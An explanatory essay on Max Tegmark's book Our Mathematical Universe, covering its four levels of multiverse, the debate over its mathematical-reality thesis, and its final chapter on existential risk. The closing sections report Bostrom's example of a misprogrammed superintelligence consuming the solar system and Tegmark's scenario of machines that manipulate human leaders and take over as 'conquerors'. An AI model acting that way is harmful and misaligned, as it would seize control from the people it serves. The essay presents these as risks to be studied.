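# Max Tegmark's Our Mathematical Universe and its final chapter on existential risk

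## The book, its author and the first three kinds of parallel universe

*Our Mathematical Universe* is a popular science book by Max Tegmark, a Swedish-American cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its thesis is that physical reality is a mathematical structure, meaning a set of abstract entities with relations between them and no other properties, and that every other such structure also exists. Tegmark builds up to this through cosmology and quantum mechanics, sorting the parallel universes that physicists discuss into four levels. The thirteenth and last chapter is about the survival of humanity. Knopf published the book in the United States in January 2014, and Allen Lane published it in Britain the same month.

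### Tegmark in 2014

Tegmark had by then published more than two hundred technical papers, twelve of them with over 500 citations, according to the introduction to Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe* (2014). Much of this work dealt with measurement, including analyses of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and studies of how galaxies cluster. The clustering work, with the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, shared first prize in *Science* magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year" for 2003.

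Tegmark also wrote papers on the nature of reality. *Parallel Universes* (2003) set out the four levels, and *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) gave the technical version of the book's thesis. In the book, he calls working on respectable cosmology by day and these "wacky" papers by night a "Dr. Jekyll/Mr. Hyde Strategy".

### How the book works

After an opening chapter, the book has three parts. "Zooming Out" (chapters 2 to 6) goes from the size of the Earth to the Big Bang and then to Levels I and II. "Zooming In" (chapters 7 and 8) goes from atoms and particles to quantum mechanics and Level III. "Stepping Back" (chapters 9 to 13) covers how the reality we perceive relates to the one outside us, presents the argument for the mathematical thesis and Level IV, and ends with the chapter on humanity's future.

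Chapter 1 closes with a table that rates each later chapter "mainstream", "controversial" or "extremely controversial". According to Kara.Reviews' *Review of Our Mathematical Universe*, the chapter also says that the science-curious should read everything, seasoned readers of popular science can skip several early chapters, and physicists can go straight to the controversial ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often* (2014), hoped that other popular authors would copy the ratings. The ratings are also useful here because the four levels of parallel universe do not have equal standing.

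### "Our Universe" and "multiverse"

Tegmark uses "our Universe" to mean the sphere of space from which light has had time to reach us in the 14 billion years since the Big Bang, rather than everything that exists. Its radius is about 4 × 10^26 metres, or some 40 billion light-years. This is more than 14 billion light-years because space expanded while the light was travelling. The book defines a parallel universe, according to The Information Philosopher, as a part of physical reality that we cannot observe but someone elsewhere in principle could. A multiverse is a collection of parallel universes.

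Tegmark writes that parallel universes "are not a theory, but a prediction of certain theories", a line that the science writer John Gribbin (2014) quoted in a review of *Our Mathematical Universe*. To argue against a multiverse is therefore to argue against the theory that implies it, and each level of multiverse follows from a different theory.

### Level I: distant space

The Level I multiverse is more space, with regions that have the same laws of physics as ours but began with matter arranged differently, so their histories differ. The book's two conditions for it, which Muehlhauser quotes, are that the early universe was an infinite space filled with hot plasma, and that some mechanism gave each region its starting irregularities at random, with no possible pattern excluded. Inflation, a burst of very fast expansion in the first fraction of a second, supplies both, but they could hold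 even if inflation turned out to be wrong.

Evidence that space is finite, or that matter runs out somewhere, would refute Level I. Einstein's theory allows a finite space that closes on itself like the surface of a ball or a doughnut, but cosmologists have looked for signs of this in the CMB and found none. Tegmark cites surveys in which the mass inside a randomly placed sphere varies a great deal at a radius of 3 × 10^23 metres, by about 1% at 10^25 metres, and by about one part in 100,000 when the radius reaches the edge of our Universe. This increasing uniformity counts against the old picture of an island of stars in an empty void.

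However, no measurement can establish that space is infinite, because a curvature too slight to detect could close it up far beyond our horizon. Aaronson points out that it would be strange if the Big Bang had created only the space we can see. Space beyond our horizon is enough for Level I as Tegmark defines it, but not for the book's most famous claim, that an exact copy of you exists.

### How far away is your copy?

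The argument for the copy relies on counting. For example, a small region with ten slots, each either empty or holding a particle, can be filled in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. If regions are filled at random and every pattern is equally likely, you would expect to look through about 1,024 other regions before finding one that matched yours. Stacked together, 1,024 regions make a cube about ten regions on a side, so the nearest match is roughly ten region-widths away.

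Tegmark does this sum for our whole Universe:

- **Slots.** The Pauli exclusion principle forbids identical protons from sharing a quantum state. At temperatures below 10^8 degrees, this limits the number of protons that could fit into our Universe to about 10^115. (It actually contains about 10^80.)
- **Arrangements.** Each slot is full or empty, so there are N = 2^(10^115) possibilities, which is roughly 10^(10^115).
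- **Distance.** The nearest identical region should be about N^(1/3) radii away, which is again roughly 10^(10^115) metres.

Neither taking the cube root nor converting radii to metres changes the rounded figure. The exponent is itself a number of more than a hundred digits. The cube root only divides it by three, and the conversion adds about 27.

A copy of you requires far fewer particles to match than a copy of everything we can see. Tegmark's crude estimate of the distance to your nearest copy is 10^(10^29) metres. A 70-kilogram body contains about 4 × 10^28 protons and neutrons, so the exponent roughly reflects the number of particles that have to match. The nearest matching sphere 100 light-years in radius, whose inhabitants would perceive just what we do for the next century, would be about 10^(10^91) metres away. Your nearest copy is probably closer than Tegmark's estimate, because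 people do not arise from particles landing at random. Planets form and life evolves in other places too, and Tegmark puts the number of habitable planets in our Universe alone at 10^20 or more.

Gribbin calls this argument "almost common sense", but it works only if the number of arrangements is finite, the number of regions is infinite, and every arrangement has some chance of occurring. Infinity alone is not enough, since the decimal 0.1000... goes on forever without repeating the 1.

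Nobody will ever visit a region that far off, which raises the question of whether any of this is science. Tegmark replies that cosmologists already reason about such regions when they reject a theory. For example, they might say that CMB data rule out the "open" model, in which space has negative curvature, with 99.9% confidence. They mean that, if the model were true, fewer than one region in a thousand would show hot and cold spots as large as the ones we see. The reply works because each outcome at Level I has a definite probability. There is no agreed way to assign such probabilities at the higher levels, a difficulty cosmologists call the measure problem.

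### Level II: other bubbles

Level II follows from a particular form of inflation. Physicists introduced inflation to explain why space is so flat, why the CMB has almost the same temperature in regions that had never been in contact, and why we see no magnetic monopoles, heavy particles that the early universe should have produced. In many versions, inflation ends in one place, which becomes a bubble of ordinary space, while quantum fluctuations keep it going elsewhere, and more bubbles form without end. Each bubble is infinite from the inside and contains its own Level I multiverse.

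You could never reach another bubble, even at the speed of light, because the space in between stretches faster than you can cross it. Regions at Level I are different in principle: their light would arrive eventually if the cosmic expansion slowed down. (At present the expansion is speeding up, and if that continues they will stay out of sight as well.)

The fundamental equations are the same in every bubble, but the laws of physics its inhabitants observe may differ, because the field that drives inflation can settle into different low-energy states. One bubble might have three large dimensions of space and another might have more. A bubble might also have two families of quarks instead of our three, or a different ratio of proton mass to electron mass.

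Tegmark's evidence here comes from coincidences. A star can have any mass from about 10^29 to 10^32 kilograms, and by Tegmark's figures life on Earth requires a Sun between 1.6 and 2.4 × 10^30 kilograms. The Sun's mass is 2.0 × 10^30. This isn't puzzling, because there are many stars and we could only have appeared near a suitable one. Tegmark applies the same reasoning to physics. If protons were 0.2% heavier, they would decay into neutrons and there would be no stable atoms. With many bubbles, some would have habitable values by chance. The argument is weaker for bubbles than for stars, because astronomers have seen other stars but no one has seen another bubble. It therefore depends entirely on how special our values really are, and Tegmark grants that physicists still argue about that.

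Level II also depends on three assumptions, which Aaronson sets out clearly, and all three must hold. Inflation must have happened. It must go on forever somewhere, which Alan Guth, Andrei Linde and others argue is hard to avoid once it starts. And the constants must vary between bubbles, as they would if the extra dimensions of string theory curled up differently in each.

### The evidence for inflation since 2014

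Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which should have left a faint twisting pattern, the B-mode signal, in the polarization of the CMB. Cosmologists express the signal's strength as r, the size of the gravitational waves relative to the ripples in density. In March 2014, two months after the book came out, the BICEP2 telescope's team at the South Pole reported finding the pattern, with r at about 0.20. In his review the following week, Aaronson wrote that independent verification would "pretty much clinch the case for inflation".

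The claim did not hold up because the team had underestimated how much of the signal came from dust in our own galaxy. A joint analysis with the Planck satellite team replaced the detection with an upper limit of r < 0.12, as Martin Bucher (2026) recounts in *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)*. The limit then fell to 0.09, 0.062 and, in 2021, 0.036, according to *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025). Balkenhol, Camphuis and colleagues (2025), in *Inflation at the End of 2025*, get r < 0.034 from the combined data. New telescopes have joined the search, but *The Simons Observatory* (2026), a report on commissioning two of them in Chile, still gives the 2021 result as the tightest limit from B-modes. In November 2026 the US Department of Energy's *Untangling the Patterns of the Cosmic Microwave Background* (2026) still described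 the signal as elusive.

This does not refute inflation, since many versions of it imply waves too weak to have been detected yet. That flexibility is a little uncomfortable, because in 2003 Tegmark counted the lack of a substantial gravitational-wave signal among inflation's successes, while in 2014 a strong signal was supposed to settle whether inflation happened.

The better evidence comes from the density ripples. Simple versions of inflation imply that these are almost, but not exactly, equally strong on all scales. If they were exactly equal, a quantity called the spectral index would be 1. Balkenhol and colleagues find 0.9682 ± 0.0032 from CMB data, and within the standard cosmological model such measurements exclude 1 at more than ten standard deviations.

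It is less clear which version of inflation is right. When Balkenhol and colleagues add galaxy-survey data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), the index rises to 0.9728 ± 0.0029. This moves Starobinsky inflation, one of the oldest models, from 2.0 to 3.9 standard deviations away from the data. It is too early to rule out the model, though, because the DESI and CMB results disagree at 2.8 standard deviations. *Reheating matters* (2026) urges caution about the model until someone explains the disagreement. Hložek (2026), in *Current and Future Constraints on the Primordial Power Spectrum*, finds that the model fits again if the analysis allows the masses of neutrinos and the number of light particle species from the early universe to vary.

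Inflation remains the leading account of the first moments, but it lacks the decisive confirmation that seemed to have arrived in 2014. Level II also requires inflation to go on forever, which none of these measurements directly tests.

### Level III: quantum branches

Level III comes from quantum mechanics and does not depend on distance. In quantum mechanics, a mathematical object called the wavefunction describes the state of a system, and the Schrödinger equation determines how it changes, smoothly and without randomness. Under this equation, an ordinary state readily becomes a superposition, in which a particle, or in principle a cat or a person, is in two conditions at once, but nobody ever sees this. In the 1920s physicists dealt with the problem by adding a rule that an observation makes the wavefunction "collapse" at random into one definite outcome.

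Hugh Everett, a student at Princeton, argued in 1957 that the rule was unnecessary. Without it, every outcome occurs, each in its own branch, and an observer in any one branch experiences the result as random. Work on decoherence, which Dieter Zeh began in 1970, later explained why the branches do not detectably affect each other. A single collision with a photon or an air molecule is enough to make a superposition of everyday objects unobservable.

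Level III is the most contentious of the first three levels. Tegmark finds this ironic because, on his account, it adds no new kinds of universe. The same quantum fluctuations gave different beginnings to distant regions and to different branches, so the same histories play out in both. Your copies are either very far away or in another branch right here.

Finding a system that violates the Schrödinger equation, and so collapses, would refute Everett's theory. Experimenters had found no such system by 2003, in tests that went up to molecules of sixty carbon atoms. In the book, Tegmark goes further and says that quantum computers work only if the wavefunction does not collapse. When Muehlhauser asked whether believers in collapse would accept that, Tegmark answered more carefully that quantum computers should work if there is no collapse, and that what happens otherwise depends on which of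 some thirteen rival interpretations one asks about. To distinguish them, he imagines a physicist, Alice, who measures an electron in a sealed spaceship, and asks whether her brain is then in a superposition as far as Bob, who is outside, can tell. Everett's answer is yes, while supporters of the older Copenhagen view disagree among themselves. A working quantum computer therefore counts only against theories in which collapse happens at or below the computer's scale. Someone who thinks collapse begins with larger systems, or with conscious observers, can accept that quantum computers work and still reject Everett's branches.

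### Two terms for the last chapter

Level IV, the last level, is the multiverse of all mathematical structures. The book's final chapter covers existential risk and superintelligence, two topics from outside cosmology.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers more than extinction, because it includes futures in which people survive but can never achieve most of what was once possible.

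A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the human level at nearly all tasks. Bostrom had already listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways the world might end. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculator to solve it.

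## The argument that reality is a mathematical structure

Levels I to III come from theories in physics, but Level IV comes from a philosophical argument. Its starting point is most scientists' belief that the world does not depend on us, and its conclusion is that every mathematical structure is as real as the world we live in.

### Removing the baggage

The premise is that physical reality exists completely independently of humans, which is called the External Reality Hypothesis (ERH). A few people reject it, including solipsists and perhaps those followers of the Copenhagen interpretation who hold that nothing is real until someone observes it.

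Physicists hope to find a complete description of this reality, a "theory of everything". In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark argues that if the ERH is true, such a description must make sense to beings who share none of our concepts, such as aliens or future supercomputers. They would not understand human concepts like "particle" and "observation", which Tegmark calls "baggage". His extreme example is the Norse myth of Yggdrasil, a giant tree whose trunk supports the Earth. The myth is all baggage, because nothing in it defines "tree" or "Earth". You could remove some baggage by describing the tree as an arrangement of atoms, and more by describing the atoms as a state of quantum fields. Even quantum mechanics has some baggage, because textbooks state several of its postulates in plain English.

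If you remove all human concepts from a description of reality, every remaining symbol is just a label. That leaves only entities and the relations between them, which is a mathematical structure.

### One structure in two notations

A small example shows what it means for labels not to matter. Take the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and add them as on a clock with three hours, so that 2 + 1 = 0:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 |
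|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Now take an equilateral triangle and three ways of turning it: leave it alone (e), turn it by a third of a circle (a), or turn it by two thirds (b). The table shows the result of doing one turn and then another:

| then | e | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | e | a | b |
| **a** | a | b | e |
| **b** | b | e | a |

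Replacing 0, 1 and 2 with e, a and b turns the first table into the second. The two are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one correspondence between their elements preserves every relation. Both describe the same structure, the three-element group C₃. Multiplying on the three-hour clock gives a different structure, because its row for 0 is all zeros and renaming the elements of either table can't produce a row that repeats a single element.

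Tegmark (2026), in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, makes this definition exact. A "presentation" is a particular choice of sets and functions, such as either table. A mathematical structure is the class of all presentations that you can turn into each other by renaming elements.

There is still some choice about when two descriptions count as the same structure. Adding a second table to C₃ that lists which turn undoes which provides no new information, since in this group you can undo any turn by doing it twice more. But under Tegmark's definition the result is a different structure, because it has an extra function. He considers a broader definition that would treat the two as the same, but decides against it because it would also merge some groups that mathematicians treat as distinct.

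### From "described by" to "is"

So far the argument gives us a structure that describes reality completely. The Mathematical Universe Hypothesis (MUH) makes the stronger claim that "our external physical reality is a mathematical structure." Tegmark bases this step on isomorphism. We say that the clock and the triangle involve one group, not two that happen to match. In the same way, Tegmark concludes that if reality matches a structure element for element and relation for relation, reality is that structure.

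Tegmark treats time as part of the mathematical structure, which is how he reconciles a structure that never changes with a world where things happen. He distinguishes between the "bird" view of a mathematician studying the structure from outside and the "frog" view of someone living in it. If the frog sees two particles orbiting each other, the bird sees two motionless strands in four-dimensional spacetime, twisted together like a double helix. The frog is also a very complicated bundle of strands, and its sense of time passing comes from how the bundle is arranged along its length.

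### The step to Level IV

The MUH covers only one structure, our universe. To extend the argument to other structures, Tegmark takes up the physicist John Wheeler's question of why these equations and not others. If only our structure were physically real, something would have to explain why it differs from all the others in this way. Tegmark avoids this problem by proposing that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same thing. Any structure that contains observers is then a physical world to them. Stephen Hawking had asked what "breathes fire into the equations" to make a universe for them to describe, and Tegmark replies that nothing has to.

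This step also requires the premise that all mathematical structures exist, which philosophers call Platonism. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2014), in the review *Our Mathematical Universe?*, somewhat reluctantly accepts this premise and agrees that, together with the MUH, it implies Level IV. The physicist Gil Jannes (2009), in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"*, thinks that mathematics is partly a human construction and cites the old complaint that Platonism posits more objects than anyone needs.

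Aaronson is not convinced that Wheeler's question needs such an answer. In the comments under his review, he compares it to asking why only one person gets to be you, when you had to be someone. He also points out that Level IV leaves a larger riddle of why everything exists.

Level IV does not contain everything that people can imagine. Tegmark's example is the sentence "God created Adam and Eve". Without its baggage, the sentence describes only a structure of three elements, one of which has a certain relation to the other two. That structure does not include omnipotence. Adding it would mean defining it through further elements and relations, which may not be possible to do consistently.

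The contents of Level IV depend on the definition of "mathematical structure", and mathematicians don't all accept Tegmark's. In *On Conway's Numbers and Games, the Von Neumann Universe* (2025), a mathematician finds it unsatisfactory and sketches two replacements. One includes only pure sets, which are sets built entirely from other sets. The other is much looser and includes every object in every category.

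### The computable version

Some structures are hard to specify fully because we may be unable to compute their functions. One example consists of the whole numbers and a function that maps each number n to the next prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. A program could search upwards from n, but Tegmark noted in November 2026 that nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such primes, so the search might never end. Other functions cannot be computed at all. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

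Tegmark therefore considers a narrower claim, the Computable Universe Hypothesis. It holds that programs guaranteed to stop can define every relation in the structure we live in. This differs from the idea that we live in a simulation, because these programs only specify the relations, while a simulation would compute our history step by step.

The restriction has two advantages. Each computable structure has a finite description, so there are only as many of these structures as there are whole numbers. Level IV as a whole would not be a computable structure, which avoids the paradoxes that arise when a collection contains itself.

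Almost every successful theory in physics breaks the computability rule. These theories use real numbers, and a typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern, so a program can't take one as input. Tegmark suggests that continuous quantities might be approximations to something discrete, as when physicists treat air as a smooth fluid although it consists of atoms. Experiments do not rule this out, because no measurement has been more precise than about one part in 10^22. But nobody has a working discrete replacement for current physics, and in the 2026 paper Tegmark declines to say whether uncomputable structures should count.

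### Does reality have a structure, or is it one?

Butterfield accepts the ERH and agrees that reality must have a description free of human ingredients, but he disputes Tegmark's conclusion that reality is a mathematical structure. A structure in pure mathematics consists of objects about which we assume only that they obey certain rules, whereas a structure in physics assigns quantities such as mass and charge to things. A physical structure can be an instance of a mathematical one without being identical to it, just as Butterfield's family is an instance of "being more than two in number" but is not that property. Butterfield therefore concludes that the ERH shows at most that reality instantiates a mathematical structure. He thinks Tegmark reaches the stronger claim by using "mathematical structure" in both senses.

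Tegmark had answered a similar objection three months earlier. Aaronson had written that any science student should accept that the physical world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure, but he declined to say that it *is* one. In the comments, Tegmark asked what additional properties such a world could have, and whether Aaronson agreed that they would have to be completely unobservable.

Aaronson replied that the additional property is physical existence. If you stub your toe on a brown rock, he wrote, you could encode every fact about the rock in some large whole number, but you still wouldn't have stubbed your toe on the number. His point is that a perfect encoding of a thing is not the thing. The example is not quite fair to Tegmark, because his isomorphism covers the whole world, including the toe, so the encoded toe does hit the encoded rock. Aaronson and Tegmark disagree about whether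 that would hurt anyone.

Butterfield's candidate for the additional property is the intrinsic nature of physical quantities. If every positive charge became negative and vice versa, the laws of electromagnetism would work just as before, so the two kinds of charge have the same relations. Butterfield says that the new state would differ from the old one, so there is more to charge than its relations. Tegmark's definition implies that the two states are the same. C₃ has the same kind of symmetry, since swapping 1 and 2 throughout its table gives the same table back, and nobody thinks that the swap creates a second group. The charge example illustrates the disagreement but doesn't settle it, and Butterfield claims only that it makes his view plausible.

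Tegmark's question challenges his critics, because it is awkward to believe in a property that could never make any observable difference. But it does not complete the proof, since the ERH is about a reality that doesn't depend on us, and such a reality could well have features we can't detect.

Hamlin (2025) concedes this in *The universal theory of structure*, the most careful recent defence of the MUH. He splits the hypothesis into a weak claim, that mathematics can describe physical reality exactly and completely, and a strong claim, that physical reality is a structure. He holds that the ERH supports the weak claim without strictly implying it, and that the step from weak to strong is an inference to the best explanation. If structures exist anyway and can account for all of physics, he sees no reason to add an unexplained extra layer. Some object that structures are abstract and have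 no place in space or time. Hamlin replies that the universe as a whole isn't located in space or time either, because space and time are inside it.

Hamlin's version seems to me the right way to put the case, but it changes the book's argument considerably. Tegmark argues that anyone who believes in an external world must accept the MUH. In Hamlin's version, someone who believes in an external world can still reject the MUH if they doubt that structures exist independently or think the extra layer is worth having.

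### Jannes's objections

Jannes had raised three problems before the book came out. The first is close to Butterfield's. Jannes objects that the external world we all believe in is the one we can observe and bump into, and that Tegmark's argument replaces it with a world of abstract objects, whose existence is much more doubtful.

The second problem Jannes raises is that mathematics may leave out physical differences. A harmonic oscillator, such as an ideal spring, takes the same time to complete each swing however large the swing is. For an anharmonic oscillator, the time generally varies with the size of the swing. Yet with a suitable choice of coordinates, the equations for the two become identical. Jannes concludes that the mathematics does not capture all of the physics, but he adds in a footnote that this change of coordinates generally fails for oscillators that move in two or more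 dimensions. The example is therefore weak evidence about a universe that has an enormous number of moving parts and whose structure includes the clocks and rulers used to tell the oscillators apart.

The third problem is Tegmark's assumption that any intelligent being, including an alien, could understand mathematics. Jannes points out that this is partly an empirical question. The other intelligent creatures we know of are animals, and they get no further than counting and simple sums. AI systems now prove new theorems, but they learned mathematics from us, so they can't show that it is independent of humans. Hamlin replies bluntly that if mathematics isn't objective, it is hard to see what would be.

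### Predictions

Tegmark says the MUH is testable. His main prediction is that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature. He also thinks the MUH explains what the physicist Eugene Wigner called the unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics. On this view, mathematics describes the world well because the world is mathematical.

Peter Woit (2014), in a blog review of *Our Mathematical Universe*, objects that this prediction follows from the ordinary idea that physical laws are mathematical and has no bearing on whether other structures exist. Aaronson doubts that the prediction could fail, since it is hard to see how anyone would recognise a discovery that mathematics couldn't describe, or write a paper about it. He adds that Tegmark can claim support whether the laws turn out to be elegant or messy, by taking elegant laws to show that the universe is mathematical and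 messy ones to show that we live in a random structure among those that allow life.

The 2007 paper contains a second, stricter test. A mathematical structure never changes, so nothing in it can happen by pure chance. Tegmark accepts that proof of true randomness in the laws of physics would refute the MUH. If experiments keep failing to find a random collapse of the wavefunction, that supports Everett's branches but doesn't establish the MUH, because someone can accept the branches without believing in Level IV.

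The book's direct test of Level IV, on page 354, extends the fine-tuning argument for Level II from the constants of physics to the equations themselves. We might find that our equations allow life only for a narrow range of constants, and that most other possible equations don't allow it for any constants. It would then be a remarkable coincidence that ours allow life if they were the only equations that described a real universe, but if all equations did, we would naturally find ourselves in a universe whose equations allow life.

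Aaronson finds this "totally unpersuasive". Whether the range is narrow depends on what counts as a small change to the laws and what counts as an intelligent observer. Woit says there is no reason to expect the facts to turn out this way, and that the test relies on a measure on the space of all mathematical structures, which he considers nonsensical.

### The measure problem

A measure is a rule for how much each possibility counts. You need one before you can say that something is rare, typical or a coincidence. If there are finitely many possibilities, you can count them, but counting doesn't work if there are infinitely many. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers and infinitely many multiples of ten, and you can pair them off one to one. We say that even numbers are more common only because we are used to taking the numbers in order, and mathematical structures have no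 natural order.

Aaronson shows the difficulty with a simple question: how much of Level IV is made up of worlds with one cube in them and nothing else? You could try to answer it like this:

1. List every computer program that marks its own end, so that no program is the beginning of a longer one.
2. Give each program of n bits a weight of 1/2^n. A 10-bit program then counts for 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program for half as much. The weights add up to no more than 1.
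3. Add up the weights of all the programs that produce a cube and then stop.

The total is a definite number, but no program could calculate it exactly, and it depends on the programming language. If the shortest program for a cube takes 40 bits in one language and 50 in another, its weight differs by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand. You also have to decide whether a cube needs faces or only corners and edges, and how to tell whether a string of ones and zeros describes one. And if two programs describe the same cube, you need to know whether they describe one universe or two.

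Tegmark suggested the same weighting in 2007, because it favours simple structures and might help explain why our laws are fairly simple. It would avoid another of Woit's criticisms, that if you count structures equally, the complicated ones vastly outnumber the simple ones. But Tegmark also called the dependence on the encoding a major concern and said there was no obvious candidate for the right encoding. His 2026 paper defines structures in a language with nine commands, and mentions another with seven, in which programs tend to be slightly longer. He doesn't propose either as a basis for probabilities, and I see no physical reason to prefer one over the other.

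In reply to critics, Tegmark has pointed out that the measure problem is also unsolved at Level II, so it can hardly be fatal to Level IV in particular. But the problem is worse at Level IV, because nothing produces mathematical structures, whereas the bubbles at Level II are produced by a physical process, inflation, which might one day provide a way to count them. Woit adds that Tegmark cannot even characterise the space he wants to put a measure on.

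The number of structures depends heavily on the definition used, even when everything is finite. A three-by-three table like the ones above can be filled in 19,683 ways. Tegmark counts 3,330 structures if tables that differ only in their labels are treated as the same, and 411 under the broader definition that he considered and rejected. Anyone making a claim about what a typical structure is like, as the fine-tuning test requires, would first have to specify which of these to count.

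## What the final chapter says about humanity's survival

In chapter 13, the book's last, Tegmark turns from what exists to how long humanity will survive. The chapter's title, "Life, Our Universe and Everything", adapts one by the novelist Douglas Adams. Its five parts cover the size of physical reality, the future of physics, the end of our Universe, the future of life, and whether you are insignificant.

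### Size, physics and the end of our Universe

Tegmark summed up the book's lesson about size in *Cosmic Quest* (2014), Naff's two-part interview with him for *The Humanist* magazine. He said people have repeatedly underestimated the cosmos and, just as often, their own ability to understand it.

Tegmark's hopes for physics rest on the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis (MUH). He told Naff that if everything has only mathematical properties, then nothing is beyond understanding and only our imagination limits us. But as Fourmilab's 2014 review of the book explains, numbers such as the constants of physics would then be part of our address in the multiverse, so it would be pointless to search for a first principle that fixes them.

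In chapter 12, as quoted by a reader in the comments on Woit's blog, Tegmark writes that an "infinitely intelligent mathematician" could in principle derive all the properties of all parallel universes. Human physicists are in a weaker position, so the optimism needs qualifying. Church and Turing's result also means that even if a universe follows exact mathematical rules, there can be questions about it that no program can answer.

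Cosmologists once expected our Universe to grow colder and darker as the stars burned out. *This is the way the world ends* (Battersby, 2014) lists several other possibilities they were discussing by then. Space might collapse in a "big crunch", or its expansion might tear everything apart in a "big rip". In a "big snap", stretching space would expose its graininess, much as enlarging a digital photograph exposes its pixels. The vacuum might also change suddenly into something else.

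The rest of the chapter depends on how much time humanity may have left. Tegmark told Naff that life could have billions or trillions of years ahead of it and at least 10^57 times more room. No law of physics prevents life from spreading through much of our Universe.

### Why the urgent dangers are close

Tegmark charts the existential risks to this future. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, summarised the chart as showing that humanity could go extinct in many ways, but that very few of them are at all likely in the next 150 years or so. Those few include nuclear war, a global pandemic and AI.

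The urgent dangers are near-term because they come from technology. In *We're Not Insignificant After All*, Tegmark (2007) wrote that this century would give us the means either to destroy ourselves or to spread life through the cosmos. He doubted that such an unstable situation could last another hundred years.

Humanity's long survival suggests that natural dangers are less pressing than those from new technologies. Tegmark puts human history at 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the odds of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 23,000, so the true risk is probably much lower. This isn't conclusive, because only a species that survived could make the calculation. We have no such record with new technologies. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for less than a century. Tegmark calls running the risk of nuclear war playing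 Russian roulette with civilisation. Even a 1% chance of all-out war each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, would add up to 78% over 150 years.

Tegmark thinks people pay far too little attention to humanity's survival. His favourite example is Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Tegmark credits him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear attack, and asks why more people have heard of the pop singer Justin Bieber. In *Life As We Know It*, a 2013 essay for the website Edge, he compared the Earth to a spaceship with no captain. He estimated that its crew spends less than a millionth of its resources on preventing disasters such as asteroid collisions, on-board explosions and overheating.

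The book's physics is relevant to this neglect. Tegmark argues early on that evolution gave us intuitions only for what helped our ancestors survive, so we should expect the truth about very large or very small things to sound absurd. He told Muehlhauser that rejecting ideas because they sound absurd is bad for scientists and dangerous for any species that hopes to avoid extinction. That is a good reason to examine strange claims, but it doesn't make any of them more likely, so each risk still needs its own supporting argument.

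### The dispute over nuclear war

Muehlhauser thought the chart basically right but proposed three changes. One was to replace "global pandemic" with "synthetic biology", because an engineered pathogen is more likely than a natural one to kill everybody. Tegmark agreed and said he had mostly meant man-made pandemics. Another was to add molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Tegmark replied that its most dangerous forms overlap with synthetic biology or AI, which the chart already covered.

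Tegmark and Muehlhauser disagreed about the third change, which was to play down nuclear war. Tegmark accepted that the explosions themselves could not kill everyone, but he worried about what would follow. Citing the climate scientist Alan Robock, he said that smoke from the fires could lower summer temperatures by about 20°C across most of North America, Europe and Asia, and crops would fail. With infrastructure in ruins, survivors might be unable to control pandemics among the starving, or armed gangs searching the planet for food. Muehlhauser had pointed to reassuring estimates, such as how much edible matter would remain, but Tegmark was unconvinced because nobody had seriously tried to model how these failures would interact.

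He also argued that to call something an existential risk, we need only "reasonable doubt" about the claim that it can't wipe us out. This is a fair test of whether a danger deserves study, but it doesn't help rank dangers, because a great many would pass. The point about interactions is stronger, since we can't learn much from an estimate of the food left on Earth about whether anyone could still distribute it. Bostrom's definition also helps Tegmark's case, because a war would count under it even if some people survived, as long as they could never rebuild.

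How much a nuclear war would cool the climate is still uncertain. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies found large uncertainties along the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, cooling and lost harvests. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

### The argument about superintelligence

*Life As We Know It* contains an earlier version of Tegmark's argument about superintelligence, which starts from the claim that superintelligence is possible. Our brains are collections of particles that obey the laws of physics, and no law prevents particles from being arranged to do more advanced computations. This does not show when superintelligence might arrive. Tegmark noted that many experts were sceptical, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2030. Many forecasts have since moved closer to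 Kurzweil's, though experts still disagree widely about the date.

Tegmark next argues that the effects of superhuman machine intelligence would be explosive. He takes this from the mathematician Irving Good, who pointed out in 1965 that such machines could design even better ones. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later called the resulting intelligence explosion "the singularity". Whoever or whatever controlled the machines would soon outsmart the financial markets, out-invent human researchers and manipulate human leaders. Merging with the machines might not help, because the merger could be more like a hostile takeover.

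Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on how fast each improvement leads to the next. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last. Then any number of redesigns would fit into four years. But if each redesign is twice as hard as the last, and each generation of machines is only twice as good at the work, every redesign takes two years and progress is steady. We can't tell from Good's observation which of these to expect.

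Tegmark thinks superintelligence might solve most of our problems, even mortality, and spread life through space, or it might destroy everything we care about. He compares future machines to children. Parents are proud of a child who surpasses them, but not if the child is a brilliant mass murderer. We could see the machines as our descendants if they kept our most cherished goals and the change was gradual, but otherwise they would be our conquerors.

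Tegmark concludes that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, we should spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the problem and deciding what to do. He made the same recommendation in "Humanity in Jeopardy", an essay dated 13 January 2014, the month the book came out. In the United States alone, 1% of GDP was then roughly $170 billion a year.

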